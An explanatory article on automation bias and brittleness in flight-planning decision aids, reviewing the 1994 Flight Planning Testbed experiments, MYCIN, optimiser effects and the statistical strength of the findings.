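# How a computer-generated plan shown first affects human planners' judgment

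## What changes when a person reviews a computer's plan instead of making one?

Much planning software produces a complete plan, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. For example, an airline crew crossing the central United States might need a new route because a line of thunderstorms is building across theirs. The planning screen already shows a detour that bends north, passes through a gap between two storm cells and rejoins the original route, adding four minutes to the flight. It also shows the arrival time and remaining fuel. The captain studies the detour and the weather on either side of it, sees nothing wrong, and accepts the plan.

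The case is invented, but the difficulty is ordinary. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, tells pilots in *Thunderstorms* (2013) to keep at least 20 miles from heavy radar echoes, so a gap between two of them should be at least 40 miles wide. It also warns that storms may have moved since the radar pictures sent up from the ground were made. If the screen had shown only the weather, the captain would have had to start by asking how long the line of storms was, where it was heading and which end to go around, and might never have considered the gap.

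Since at least the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have examined how reviewing a plan differs from making one. Layton, Smith and McCoy asked in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994) how a computer's alternative plans change the way a person explores the data, looks for other routes and judges them.

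### Changing the route of a flight in the air

En-route flight planning means changing an aircraft's route after takeoff. A flight plan sets out the altitudes, the headings and the route, which is a series of navigational fixes (named points on the map) and the airways that join them. Crews rarely fly the original plan exactly, because storms develop where none were forecast, expected tailwinds don't appear, runways close and passengers fall ill. Layton and colleagues describe small amendments as frequent and large ones as common.

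Several people are involved in an amendment. The dispatcher is a licensed planner who works for the airline on the ground. The FAA's *Responsibility for operational control* (2014), a US rule for domestic airline flights, makes the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning before departure. After take-off, the dispatcher must monitor the flight, pass on safety information, and cancel or redispatch the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain thinks it cannot safely continue as planned. The captain commands the aircraft. The FAA (2010) held in a legal interpretation that a dispatcher may not declare an in-flight emergency against the captain's judgment, and may declare one alone only when contact with the captain fails. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, and the FAA can refuse a route even if everyone at the airline accepts it.

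Smith, Layton and McCoy note in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems* that only the flight crew has some information, such as the view from the cockpit and spoken reports from other aircraft, while a computer can more easily access or process other information. This was one of their reasons for choosing flight planning to study planning aids.

The goals in choosing a route also compete. A wide detour keeps the aircraft clear of the storm, but it delays the arrival and burns fuel, and fuel in reserve is itself a safety margin. A smoother altitude may have worse winds. There is no agreed way to weigh minutes against comfort, or fuel against distance from a storm, and Layton and colleagues concluded that where pilots differ over such trade-offs, there may be no objective way to say who is right. When a computer picks a single route, a person who accepts it also accepts the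 trade-offs built into it.

Airlines now use such tools daily. Kahn (2021), in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time*, described the first large deployment, of a system called Flyways. Before Flyways, Alaska's dispatchers usually picked from a short menu of "canned routes" the airline had prepared, rather than building a route from scratch. Flyways estimates where every other aircraft will be and how the weather will develop, and shows the dispatcher a custom route when it finds one that uses less fuel than the canned route. During the trial, it saved 5.3 minutes of flying time per flight. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, reported that Delta and United have since adopted it. The FAA has given the company behind Flyways an $875 million contract for a national system, SMART.

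SMART draws on 200 data streams to recommend ways to manage the airspace, according to the FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control*. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the system covered all 22 US centers that control en-route traffic, although members of Congress had raised concerns about testing and oversight. Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026) reports early results: after starting over Washington on 21 September, the system helped reroute 180 flights, saving an average of ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight.

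### What the tool takes over

Planning has four parts: situation assessment, generating options, evaluating them and choosing one. Situation assessment means working out what is going on, and what could change, before choosing an action. For the crew in front of the storms, that means reading the radar and the forecast and deciding how far to trust them. The crew then generates options by finding routes round the northern end, round the southern end, or over the top, and evaluates them by comparing fuel, time, turbulence and distance from the weather.

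In practice, the parts of planning overlap, and trying to generate an option can improve the assessment of the situation. For example, a pilot who tries to draw a route past the northern end of a line of storms may discover, while placing the next leg, how close that leg comes to a growing cell.

A tool that displays a complete route has done all the generating for that route and much of the evaluating, since it has computed the fuel and time and checked the route against whatever limits its designers or users set. It has also done some of the assessing, because the software must treat the forecast in some way, for instance as certain. The person still makes the choice and can still open every weather map. But the pilot can now start by checking the displayed route for problems, rather than by working out where the aircraft could go, as an empty map would require. A route may pass that check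 even if there is a better one that the tool hasn't shown and the pilot hasn't considered.

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their paper also contains the widely cited form of a ten-step scale that originated in Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles.

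| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
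| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The route on the captain's screen is an example of level 4. It would be level 5 if the captain's approval also sent the route straight to the aircraft's navigation computer. Because one number describes a tool poorly, Parasuraman and colleagues rated automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Generating, evaluating and choosing are all part of selecting a decision. A planning tool can leave the decision to the person and still do nearly all the analysis behind it.

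The scale also leaves out timing. A computer's route is at level 4 whether it appears before the pilot has looked at the weather or after the pilot has drawn a route. The scale has no separate level for plan-first presentation, which means showing the computer's plan before the person has formed their own judgment.

### Anchoring, automation bias and overreliance

Three terms recur in this field, and writers sometimes use them as if they were interchangeable.

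Anchoring is the pull of a starting value or proposal on a later judgment, beyond what the information in it justifies. Suppose a pilot starting with an empty map would have passed 40 miles north of a storm. The computer instead proposes passing at 20 miles, which the pilot finds a little tight and moves out to 25. Some of the shift from 40 miles towards 20 can be sensible, since the computer may have better wind data. Only the excess is anchoring, so it is hard to measure outside an experiment.

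Automation bias covers two kinds of error, which Skitka calls errors of commission and errors of omission in *Automation*, a report to NASA. An error of commission is following wrong automated advice, as when a dispatcher accepts a route through a storm that the radar plainly shows. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it. For example, a dispatcher might overlook a storm because no alert sounded.

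In one of the report's experiments, 80 students did simulated flight tasks, keeping a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and the students using it missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for the students without it. At six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six. The experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. The students also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94. Over all 100 events the aided group still did better, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68. Students reacting to gauges are very different from professionals weighing routes, but the experiment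 shows that a warning about a fallible tool may not be enough to make people check it, even when the correct reading is on the same screen.

Overreliance means accepting a machine's advice when rejecting it would have been better. A crew overrelies on the computer if it takes the suggested route through the gap when the radar gave good reason to go round. The term describes this outcome without explaining it. The crew may have anchored on the computer's route, never opened the radar display, or looked at it and misjudged how fast the cells were growing, and each of these needs a different remedy. Layton and colleagues considered "overreliant" and "overtrusting" as explanations for their own pilots' behaviour but set them aside as "rather shallow labels".

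### The person as safety valve

Planning tools are brittle, meaning they tend to fail, often without warning, in situations their model leaves out or gets wrong. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith et al. (1997) describe the typical "safety valve" as keeping a person "in the loop" who applies their own expertise and makes the final decision. Airlines reason the same way. Alaska's head of network operations control told Rose that Flyways offers suggestions and does not decide the route.

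Human review sometimes clearly works as a safeguard. Kahn gives the example of a Flyways route that heads straight for a dangerous-looking storm because the software predicts that the storm will be gone by the time the aircraft arrives. A dispatcher who doubts the forecast can pick another route. In the airline's six-month trial, dispatchers accepted only 32 percent of the suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. They were clearly not approving everything, but the acceptance rate doesn't measure whether they rejected the right ones. They could have rejected many good routes while accepting the few that were dangerous.

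The figure that matters is how often people accept a plan when the plan is bad:

P(bad plan accepted) = P(computer's plan is bad) × P(person accepts it, given that it is bad)

It is tempting to fill in the last term from how well people plan by themselves. Say that the computer's route is bad in 2 cases out of 100, and that a pilot alone would choose badly in 10 out of 100. If the pilot's review were as good as the pilot's planning, and failed independently of the computer, a bad route would get through in 2 cases out of 1,000. But suppose that seeing the route makes the pilot less likely to notice what is wrong with it, so that half the bad routes pass. Then the figure is 10 out of 1,000, five times as many. (The numbers are made up. In this example the pair still does far better than the pilot alone, so a weak safety valve is not in itself an argument against the tool.)

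Smith et al. tested 30 pilots and 27 dispatchers and found that a computer's recommendation, if shown early in a person's own work on a problem, can influence how they assess the situation and evaluate alternatives. They also found that a poor recommendation at that stage can lead to a poor decision.

That finding could mean that seeing a computer's plan at all changes judgment, or that seeing it first does, and people often confuse the two claims. Separating them requires three groups of planners: one that never sees the computer's plan, one that sees it after committing to its own, and one that sees it at the start. Comparing the first two groups measures the effect of seeing the plan, and comparing the last two measures the effect of seeing it earlier. Comparing the first group with the third mixes the two effects. The 1994 experiment came close to that mixed comparison, because one version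 of its tool never suggested a route, one did so on request, and one did so at the start without being asked.

If seeing the computer's plan at all harms planners' judgment, the only sure protection is to withhold it, but then the airline also loses the benefit of the computer's search. If the harm comes from seeing the plan first, showing it later may be enough. Flyways already differs from the plan-first case because, as Aerospace America describes it, its alerts reach dispatchers who are in the middle of planning a route.

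## Why do planning tools give bad advice in situations their designers did not model?

Good planning software produces few bad plans, and most of them come in situations where its model differs from the real world. These plans usually look just like good ones on the screen.

### Brittle expert systems

By the early 1980s, AI researchers were calling expert systems "brittle". These programs hold a specialist's knowledge of a narrow field, often as a set of rules. McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, called the programs of the day "limited and brittle" in a draft abstract (McCarthy, 1983). *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) gives the word two meanings: such programs are hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind, and they usually don't indicate when a case is outside it.

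McCarthy's main example was MYCIN, a program that used physicians' answers about a patient to recommend antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections. Within that field it scored better than practising physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial disease. But when the user entered that the patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN's model had entries for bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but none for illness or death, so it could not compare the speed of the treatment with the speed of the disease.

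Scientists came to understand the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease only after MYCIN was finished. A physician who typed in a new bacterium got the reply "unrecognized response", which was no help but at least let the physician know to look elsewhere. MYCIN's cholera advice, by contrast, looked like any of its other advice, and only someone who already knew how to treat cholera would see what was missing.

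The first big proposed fix was to give programs more general knowledge. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, observed that when people's specialist knowledge runs out, they fall back on everyday facts and on analogies with other fields. Their Cyc project aimed to write down a huge store of such knowledge over the following decade. This would help in the cholera case, where the missing facts are in any medical textbook. It would help less in flight planning, where the missing fact is often what a storm will do in the next two hours, which nobody knows.

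Later researchers tend to call the range of situations a tool can handle its "competence envelope", as in *Making Brittle Technologies Useful* (Smith, Miller and colleagues, 2017). Woods (2019), who studies how people work with complex machines, describes systems that are highly competent inside the envelope but fail suddenly and badly outside it.

### Four sources of brittleness

Smith et al. gave four reasons why a decision-support tool may be brittle. The most familiar is that designers cannot foresee every situation in which people will use it. MYCIN's builders, for example, could not have included a bacterium that nobody had yet identified. Similarly, suppose a flight route planner accounts only for thunderstorms and turbulence. If a volcano erupts, the planner could send aircraft through the ash because it treats that air as clear.

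Designers also leave things out on purpose, to save time or money or because the available technology can't handle them. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues reviewed the flight-planning tools of their time and found that most accounted for winds but generally for no other weather. One tool, Diverter, ranked alternative airports for a flight that had to land early. It scored each airport on factors such as safety, weather and fuel but ignored passengers' connections, so it could rank first an airport from which hardly any passengers could travel on. The researchers' own experimental tool, the Flight Planning Testbed, treated forecasts as certain. They knew this was a simplification, since their report lists forecast uncertainty among the things a full description of the problem needs.

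A tool built on a simplified model can miss good plans as well as suggest bad ones. Over the continental United States, 33,000 feet was an altitude for eastbound flights only, but as the same report notes, controllers might let a westbound flight use it when there was no eastbound traffic. A tool that treats the rule as absolute will never offer that altitude to a westbound crew, even when it gives the smoothest ride.

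It can be hard to tell which omissions were deliberate, because designers can simplify a task without deciding to. Hoffman (2005) describes a "reductive tendency" in which everyone's knowledge of a field, including that of the people who design tools for it, is incomplete and somewhat simplified. Designers may assume that a principle that works in one setting will work much the same way in all the others.

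The third source is a failure to predict how the tool will behave. Someone can know every rule in a program without seeing what the rules will do together. In one test case, the seemingly cautious setting of avoiding all turbulence and rain led the Testbed to a worse route, between two severe storms, than the setting that allowed a little of both. Layton and colleagues chose that case because they knew the route was poor, but they did not foresee the problem in the first case of their experiment. They had predicted in general terms that pilots who received automatic suggestions would think less about the forecast's uncertainty than pilots who drew their own routes. They failed to notice that this applied to the first case, where most of the pilots who drew their own routes stayed further from the storm than the computer's route did. They concluded that designers cannot rely on general predictions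 and have to work through particular scenarios in detail, then test the tool on users.

Finally, the programmers may fail to build what the designers intended. In another invented example, the design requires routes to stay 20 nautical miles from any storm, but the code measures distance in statute miles, which are shorter. The tool would then display routes only 17.4 nautical miles from a storm as safe. Checking the program against its design should catch this kind of fault, but it would not catch the flaw in how the Testbed handled forecasts, because that program did exactly what its design required.

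Better engineering can reduce all four problems, but probably can't eliminate them. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder argue in *Weasel*, a paper on a tool for military planners, that some brittleness is inevitable because every model is simpler than the world. They add that in complex fields it can be hard to predict when the brittleness will appear.

### Why looking for the best plan makes it worse

Many planning tools are optimisers. They search for the plan with the lowest cost, usually in fuel or time, among all those that satisfy certain constraints. For a flight near a storm, the problem might be to

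minimise C(r), subject to d(r) ≥ 20

where C(r) is the fuel that route r uses and d(r) is its distance in miles from the forecast storm. If the storm lies across the direct route, extra clearance generally costs extra fuel. The cheapest permitted route therefore passes exactly 20 miles from the storm. An optimiser will tend to put its plans on the boundary of what the model allows, and that is where an error in the model does most harm.

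The distance saved can be tiny compared with the safety margin given up. On a 400-mile straight leg with a storm in the middle, an aircraft might have to be at least 40 miles north of the line at its midpoint. The shortest route that does this bends at exactly 40 miles and is about 408 miles long. A route that bends at 55 miles is about 415 miles long. Many pilots would gladly fly the extra seven miles for 15 more miles of clearance at the midpoint. But the model counts the shorter route as perfectly safe, so the extra clearance has no value in its calculation. If the storm spreads ten miles further north than forecast, only the longer route still meets the requirement.

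Hayes and colleagues describe the Testbed's brittle routes as optimal for fuel but unnecessarily risky by human planners' standards. Woods also holds that pursuing optimality increases brittleness. Still, a route close to a storm is not always a mistake. In the first case of the 1994 experiment, the computer's fuel-efficient route passed close to the forecast storm, and Layton and colleagues considered it as reasonable as the routes some pilots drew farther away.

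Requiring routes to stay 35 miles from a storm instead of 20 protects against errors of up to 15 miles in the storm's position. But the optimiser will then place its routes at exactly 35 miles, and the larger margin does not protect against errors in quantities that nobody thought to give a margin, such as the storm's arrival time.

Choosing the best-looking plan also favours plans the tool has overrated. Suppose several routes would all really take 200 minutes, and the tool's estimate for each is equally likely to be five minutes too high or five minutes too low. If the tool picks the lower of two estimates, that estimate will be too low three times out of four, since it is too high only when both are. With ten routes, it will be too low more than 99.9 percent of the time. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A more thorough search makes it worse, unless the estimates also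 improve or the tool corrects for the effect.

### A worked example: the gap that may close

Treating a forecast as certain can lead to the wrong choice even when the forecast is usually right. In an invented example, route A runs 1,500 miles through a gap between two storms, and route B runs 1,560 miles around both. The gap is forecast to stay open. If it closes, a crew on route A will find out only on arrival and will have to fly 400 extra miles, or 1,900 in all.

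A tool that treats the forecast as certain compares 1,500 miles with 1,560 and picks A. But if p is the probability that the gap closes, the average length of route A is

1,500 + 400p

This equals 1,560 when p is 60/400, or 15 percent. Above that, B is shorter on average.

| Chance that the gap closes | Average length of A (miles) | Length of B (miles) | Shorter on average | Tool's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
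| 0% | 1,500 | 1,560 | A | A |
| 5% | 1,520 | 1,560 | A | A |
| 15% | 1,560 | 1,560 | Equal | A |
| 20% | 1,580 | 1,560 | B | A |
| 30% | 1,620 | 1,560 | B | A |

If forecasts of this kind are right eight times out of ten, then over ten such flights route A saves 60 miles on each of eight (480 miles) and adds 340 miles on each of the other two (680 miles). The airline flies 200 more miles than if it had always gone around. Yet a dispatcher who judges the tool by how each flight turns out will see it succeed eight times out of ten.

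The 15 percent threshold would rise to 30 percent if the crew could see from a distance that the gap was closing and turn early, adding only 200 miles. But average distance doesn't account for the danger of arriving at a closed gap with less fuel than planned, and a cautious planner would go around even if the chance of closure were well below 15 percent.

A better tool would include p in its model, and at 20 percent it would choose B. But its estimate of p can also be wrong. If the tool puts the chance of closure at 10 percent when it is really 25, it calculates an average of 1,540 miles for route A and recommends it, although the true average is 1,600. This model is still clearly better than the one that assumed certainty, but its weak point is now the estimate of how far to trust the forecast.

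### What the person is supposed to catch

The case for relying on a person to catch a tool's mistakes depends on that person knowing things that were not built into the tool. McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense so long as its user had some and understood the program's limits. The physician in the cholera case would presumably realise that the diarrhoea needed treating too. A pilot may similarly know that summer storms in Texas grow quickly, and so doubt that the gap between them will stay open.

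The law also relies on the person. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, Pritchett pointed out that FAA rules make the pilot in command legally responsible for the outcome of the flight, however much automation is in use. That gives the pilot a strong reason to check a suggested route, but it doesn't make errors in the route easier to see.

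People often catch such errors. According to Woods, brittle systems would fail more often if people didn't keep adapting to cover for them, and this work is almost invisible. A low number of incidents alone therefore doesn't show that an airline's planning tool is sound, because dispatchers may be quietly correcting a poor one.

The weak point of the safety-valve argument is that some failures are much easier to notice than others. Dealing with a blank screen or an error message takes little skill. The person is needed most when the tool is wrong but appears to be working normally, which is also when there is the least to prompt a closer look. The route through the closing gap comes with an arrival time and a fuel figure, like any other route. To reject it, the pilot needs some reason for doubt from outside the tool's model, perhaps a report from another aircraft or experience with similar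 storms, and has to think of using it.

Woods (2015) calls such machines "literal minded". They can act correctly for the situation in their model when the actual situation is different, and people have to notice the difference. After a failure, others ask why the people in charge didn't stop the automation, which is a much easier question once everyone knows which part of the model was wrong.

In fairness to planning tools, people also make plenty of mistakes. In one of Layton and colleagues' cases, the winds made it clearly better to pass north of the storm, but four of the ten pilots who had to draw their own routes went south. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Three of the ten never looked at the wind map. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 19 went north. Hayes and colleagues found that expert military analysts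 sometimes overlooked relevant enemy plans, or fixed on an assumption and forgot to question it when the situation changed, which is close to the brittleness seen in the tools.

A person who plans worse than the tool overall can still be a useful check on it, if the two make mistakes on different flights. The Testbed always included the winds, which some of the pilots forgot, but only the pilots could question a forecast. The arrangement works well if the pilot keeps questioning forecasts after the computer has displayed a route. If the pilot stops, the computer still makes up for the pilot's lapses with the winds, but nobody checks the forecast it relies on.

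### Can the tool detect that its model is wrong?

Software can, to some extent, warn people when a situation falls outside what it was designed to handle. MYCIN's "unrecognized response" was a crude warning of this kind, but only words missing from the program's vocabulary triggered it, and "cholera" was in the vocabulary. A route planner can do better by comparing earlier forecasts with current radar data. If a storm is 30 miles from its forecast position, the tool can mark every route that depends on that forecast as doubtful.

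A tool can also test how easily its recommendation would change. In the two-route example, even without an estimate of the chance that the gap will close, the software can display route A with a note that A is better only if that chance is below 15 percent. The pilot can then judge whether it is. But someone first has to realise that gaps can close and make that a variable in the model. The tool would give no such note about volcanic ash, because its model doesn't include ash.

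Woods argues that machines cannot determine whether their model matches the world they are in. This seems right for anything the software neither measures nor represents, since it can only check the model against the data and concepts it has. But the claim is too strong to cover every failure, because the radar comparison catches some of them. Broader knowledge should help software catch more. Large language models have learned from text much of the general knowledge that Cyc's builders meant to enter by hand, and a planner built on one could bring up ash after an eruption without a special rule. It would still need a source of information about the eruption itself.

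Warnings also have drawbacks. Suppose that 20 routes in 1,000 are bad, and that a detector flags 90 percent of the bad routes and, by mistake, 10 percent of the good ones. It will flag 18 bad routes and 98 good ones, so about five warnings in six will be false, and busy dispatchers may well start to dismiss them. The other two bad routes will get no warning, and they may be harder to catch than before because the dispatcher has a new reason to think they are safe.

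## What did the flight-planning experiments of the 1990s do and find?

How well pilots catch a brittle tool's mistakes may depend on how much of the planning the tool has already done. To test this, Layton and colleagues built three versions of a planning tool and gave each version to ten airline pilots. All 30 pilots worked through the same four storms. For one storm, the researchers knew the computer's first suggestion was a poor route. Four of the ten pilots who saw that route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who had to draw their own.

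Those numbers are small. The experiment's strongest statistical result comes from a different storm, where none of the pilots chose badly.

### The Flight Planning Testbed

Smith and colleagues designed the Flight Planning Testbed after analysing how five airline crews worked in a flight simulator. It ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. Smith and McCoy (1991), in *Enroute Flight Planning*, explain that the testbed simulated the speeds and fuel consumption of a Boeing 757 so that its figures would be consistent with what pilots expected.

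The left screen showed a map of the continental United States with the aircraft and up to four routes. Pilots could add radar, clouds, fronts, winds, navigational fixes and jet routes (high-altitude airways) to the map. They could zoom in and switch between the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead, which also moved the aircraft to its expected position. The right screen listed the altitude, fuel and turbulence for each leg of a route. Below the list, it compared the routes by arrival time, flying time, remaining fuel and distance.

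All 30 pilots had these displays. The versions differed in who proposed the routes, and when.

With the sketching-only version, the pilot proposed every route by clicking on one fix after another. Pilots could connect two fixes only if a jet route joined them, although a real crew can ask controllers for a direct course. Even in this version, the computer did much of the evaluation. It worked out the altitudes that would use the least fuel and calculated the arrival time and remaining fuel.

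The constraints version added a route finder. The pilot set a destination and the maximum turbulence and precipitation allowed, then asked the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The pilot could accept the result, change the limits and ask again, or ignore the route finder and sketch a route.

The automatic version had both of these tools and also displayed its own route as soon as the case began. It always planned this route with the strictest limits: no turbulence, no precipitation and the original destination. An experimenter read out the scenario and added that the computer had suggested the orange route on the map as an alternative to the original green one. The announcement ended with "You may accept either of these plans or develop your own." Because the pilots in this group also heard a person point out the suggestion, it may have carried some extra weight.

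### The pilots and the procedure

Smith and colleagues randomly assigned 30 male volunteers from eight major airlines to the three versions. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, with a range of 1,200 to 28,000. The researchers found no apparent link between how the pilots performed and how much they had flown or used computers.

Each session lasted three hours, about half of it training. The pilots then worked on the four cases, always in the same order. For each one, they heard a few sentences about the flight and had to decide what the aircraft should do. They thought aloud while a video camera recorded them and the computer logged the time of every action. In a debriefing, according to Smith and McCoy, the pilots judged the full range of possible routes for each case, including any they hadn't tried.

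The researchers expected pilots using the automatic version of the tool to think less about the forecast's uncertainty, and to explore fewer alternatives in detail, than pilots who drew their own routes.

### Four storms

The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the kind of route that the automatic version displayed at the start.

| Case | Choice counted | Sketching-only | Constraints | Automatic |
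|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | The computer's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | A route north of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A route north of the storm | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. The storms reached 37,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The line had a gap, but it was forecast to close. All 30 pilots went north, which was more direct than the original route, but they differed in how soon they turned back towards Chicago. The computer's route turned early and passed close to the forecast storm. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a route finder took that route. Of the pilots who could only sketch routes, only two took it, and six stayed further north.

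This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Layton and colleagues report a probability below 0.004 from a chi-square test, a standard way of comparing counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives a lower probability. It shows that if the version made no difference, a split as lopsided as 2 of 10 against 18 of 20 would occur about three times in 10,000.

The sketching-only pilots also explored more. Four of them drew routes both north and south of the storm, and none of the other 20 pilots generated both. All ten sketching-only pilots displayed the jet routes, since sketching all but required it, but only five of the pilots given an automatic suggestion did. The other five in that group judged the suggestion from the general map, without seeing which other airways they could have used.

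The researchers, however, considered the computer's route and the wider detours equally reasonable, and two of the sketching-only pilots wasted fuel by leaving the original route later than they should have. Case 1 is therefore good evidence that a route finder changes pilots' choices, but it can't show that it makes them worse. It also provides no evidence that an unrequested suggestion has more influence than a requested one, because the constraints and automatic groups chose the computer's route equally often.

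The results of case 2 favoured computer assistance. The winds were better north of the storm, but four of the sketching-only pilots passed it to the south, where it looked smaller. The chi-square test gives a probability of 0.044, just under the usual 5 percent threshold. This is modest evidence, because the researchers compared the groups on about two dozen measures across the four cases, and one such result would be unsurprising even if the versions had no effect.

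The pilots who sketched did poorly even though they explored more. Eight of them drew routes in both directions, compared with five in the constraints group and four in the automatic group. The constraints group did well mostly because they got a good suggestion, not because they checked more carefully. Only three of them opened the wind map, and nine went north.

Accounts differ on what the route finder was minimising. The 1994paper describes it as looking for the shortest route, whereas Smith and McCoy describe it as minimising fuel. The two detours were almost the same length. If the tool compared distance, it ignored the winds when it chose a side and picked the right one by chance. Its time and fuel figures did include the winds, so a pilot who generated both routes could see the difference.

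### The poor route in Case 3

The flight in Case 3 was two minutes out of Cheyenne on its way to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered over a wide area, with tops between 28,000 and 43,000 feet, and one of the highest was directly on the route. The storms were forecast to move north and slightly east, and to merge. A crew could go east or west, but both ways had problems.

When the pilot allowed no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route. That route was clear on the forecast map, but it ran between two large, severe storms that could easily have grown together, and extremely close to where the forecast placed an intense one. When the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed a western route instead. The strictest settings produced the riskier plan because the Testbed treated the forecast as certain.

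The automatic version displayed only the eastern route. To see a western one, the pilot had to sketch it or relax the limits and ask again.

Nobody flew any of these routes, so "poor" is a judgment about risk. Smith and McCoy report that the four pilots in the automatic condition who chose the eastern route concluded in the debriefing that it was a very poor choice. Hindsight may have helped, since by then they were looking at all the alternatives. Still, their conclusion suggests that they knew enough about storms to reject the route but hadn't used that knowledge in time.

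The other routes weren't all good, so counting only the eastern route makes the sketching-only group look better than it was. One sketching-only pilot flew east around the entire storm system, which took 24 percent more fuel than the western route. Two others each made six attempts before they sketched the route they chose. Some pilots, apparently without realising it, used the forecast map to plan the first few minutes of the flight, for which they needed the current one.

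To measure how much the pilots explored, Layton and colleagues counted those who generated more than one kind of route, such as one east of the storms and one west.

| Case | Sketching-only | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The researchers had expected the automatic pilots to explore less, and in Case 1 they did. In Case 3 they explored the most, and a difference between the groups as large as the one observed would arise by chance only about 2 percent of the time. Nine of the ten automatic pilots generated more than one class of solutions, so at least three of the four who took the suggested eastern route must have had another kind of route on the screen as well.

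However, the count probably makes the pilots in the automatic group look a little more thorough than they were. The computer had already put one route on their map, and if the researchers counted it, as seems likely, these pilots needed to add only one more, while pilots who could only sketch had to draw two. Having two routes on a screen also doesn't mean that a pilot compared them well. Recordings of the pilots thinking aloud suggest that several rejected the western route because of a single drawback.

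### Case 4 and the choices without a right answer

Case 4 was simpler, with a single storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans, drifting slowly northeast. The computer suggested passing north of it, which was shorter. But pilots usually pass upwind of a thunderstorm, which here meant going south. The southern route took three minutes longer and used 368 more pounds of fuel, about 2 percent.

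Seven pilots in the automatic group went north, compared with five in each of the other groups. A difference of two pilots means little in groups this small, and Layton and colleagues did not treat it as an effect. They suggested that the design might matter less here because there were fewer routes to search. Across the three groups, ten pilots went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. The researchers could not call any of these choices wrong, so a pilot who took the computer's route in Case 4 may simply have preferred it.

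Every plan in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was judged acceptable, whichever version of the tool the pilot was using. The pilots also liked the tool, and one told the researchers, "I wish we had something like this now." They may well have been right to want it for most flights.

### Is four out of ten really more than one out of ten?

The argument that an early suggestion leads people into bad decisions rests on Case 3, the only case in which the computer's suggestion was poor. In the abstract of a longer version of the study for NASA, Smith and colleagues wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The arithmetic is correct, but the counts don't establish that the design caused the difference.

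The 1994 paper gives no significance test for the choice of route in Case 3, although it gives them for Cases 1 and 2. Fisher's test is easy to do by hand here. Five of the 20 pilots in the sketching-only and automatic groups took the eastern route. Suppose that these five would have taken it whichever version they used. Then the chance that a random assignment would put at least four of them in the automatic group is

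[C(10,4) × C(10,1) + C(10,5) × C(10,0)] / C(20,5) = (2,100 + 252) / 15,504 ≈ 0.15

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k pilots from n. Chance alone would therefore produce a difference this large, in the direction the researchers predicted, about one time in seven. Counting equally large differences in the other direction doubles the figure to 0.30. Applied to all three groups, the chi-square test that gave 0.044 in Case 2 also gives about 0.30.

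The estimate for each group is just as uncertain. Wilson's method, which works reasonably well for small samples, gives a 95 percent interval of 17 to 69 percent for the automatic group and 2 to 40 percent for the sketching-only group. The true difference could be anywhere from slightly below zero to 60 percentage points. If one pilot in the automatic group had gone west and one more in the sketching-only group had taken the eastern route, the counts would have been three and two, a ratio of one and a half instead of four.

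The experiment was too small to detect the effect reliably, so this result doesn't rule it out. If the true rates were 40 percent and 10 percent, an experiment with ten pilots in each group would give a significant result on a one-sided test at the 5 percent level only about 29 times in 100. The researchers would have needed 30 to 40 pilots in each group for a good chance of detecting such a difference.

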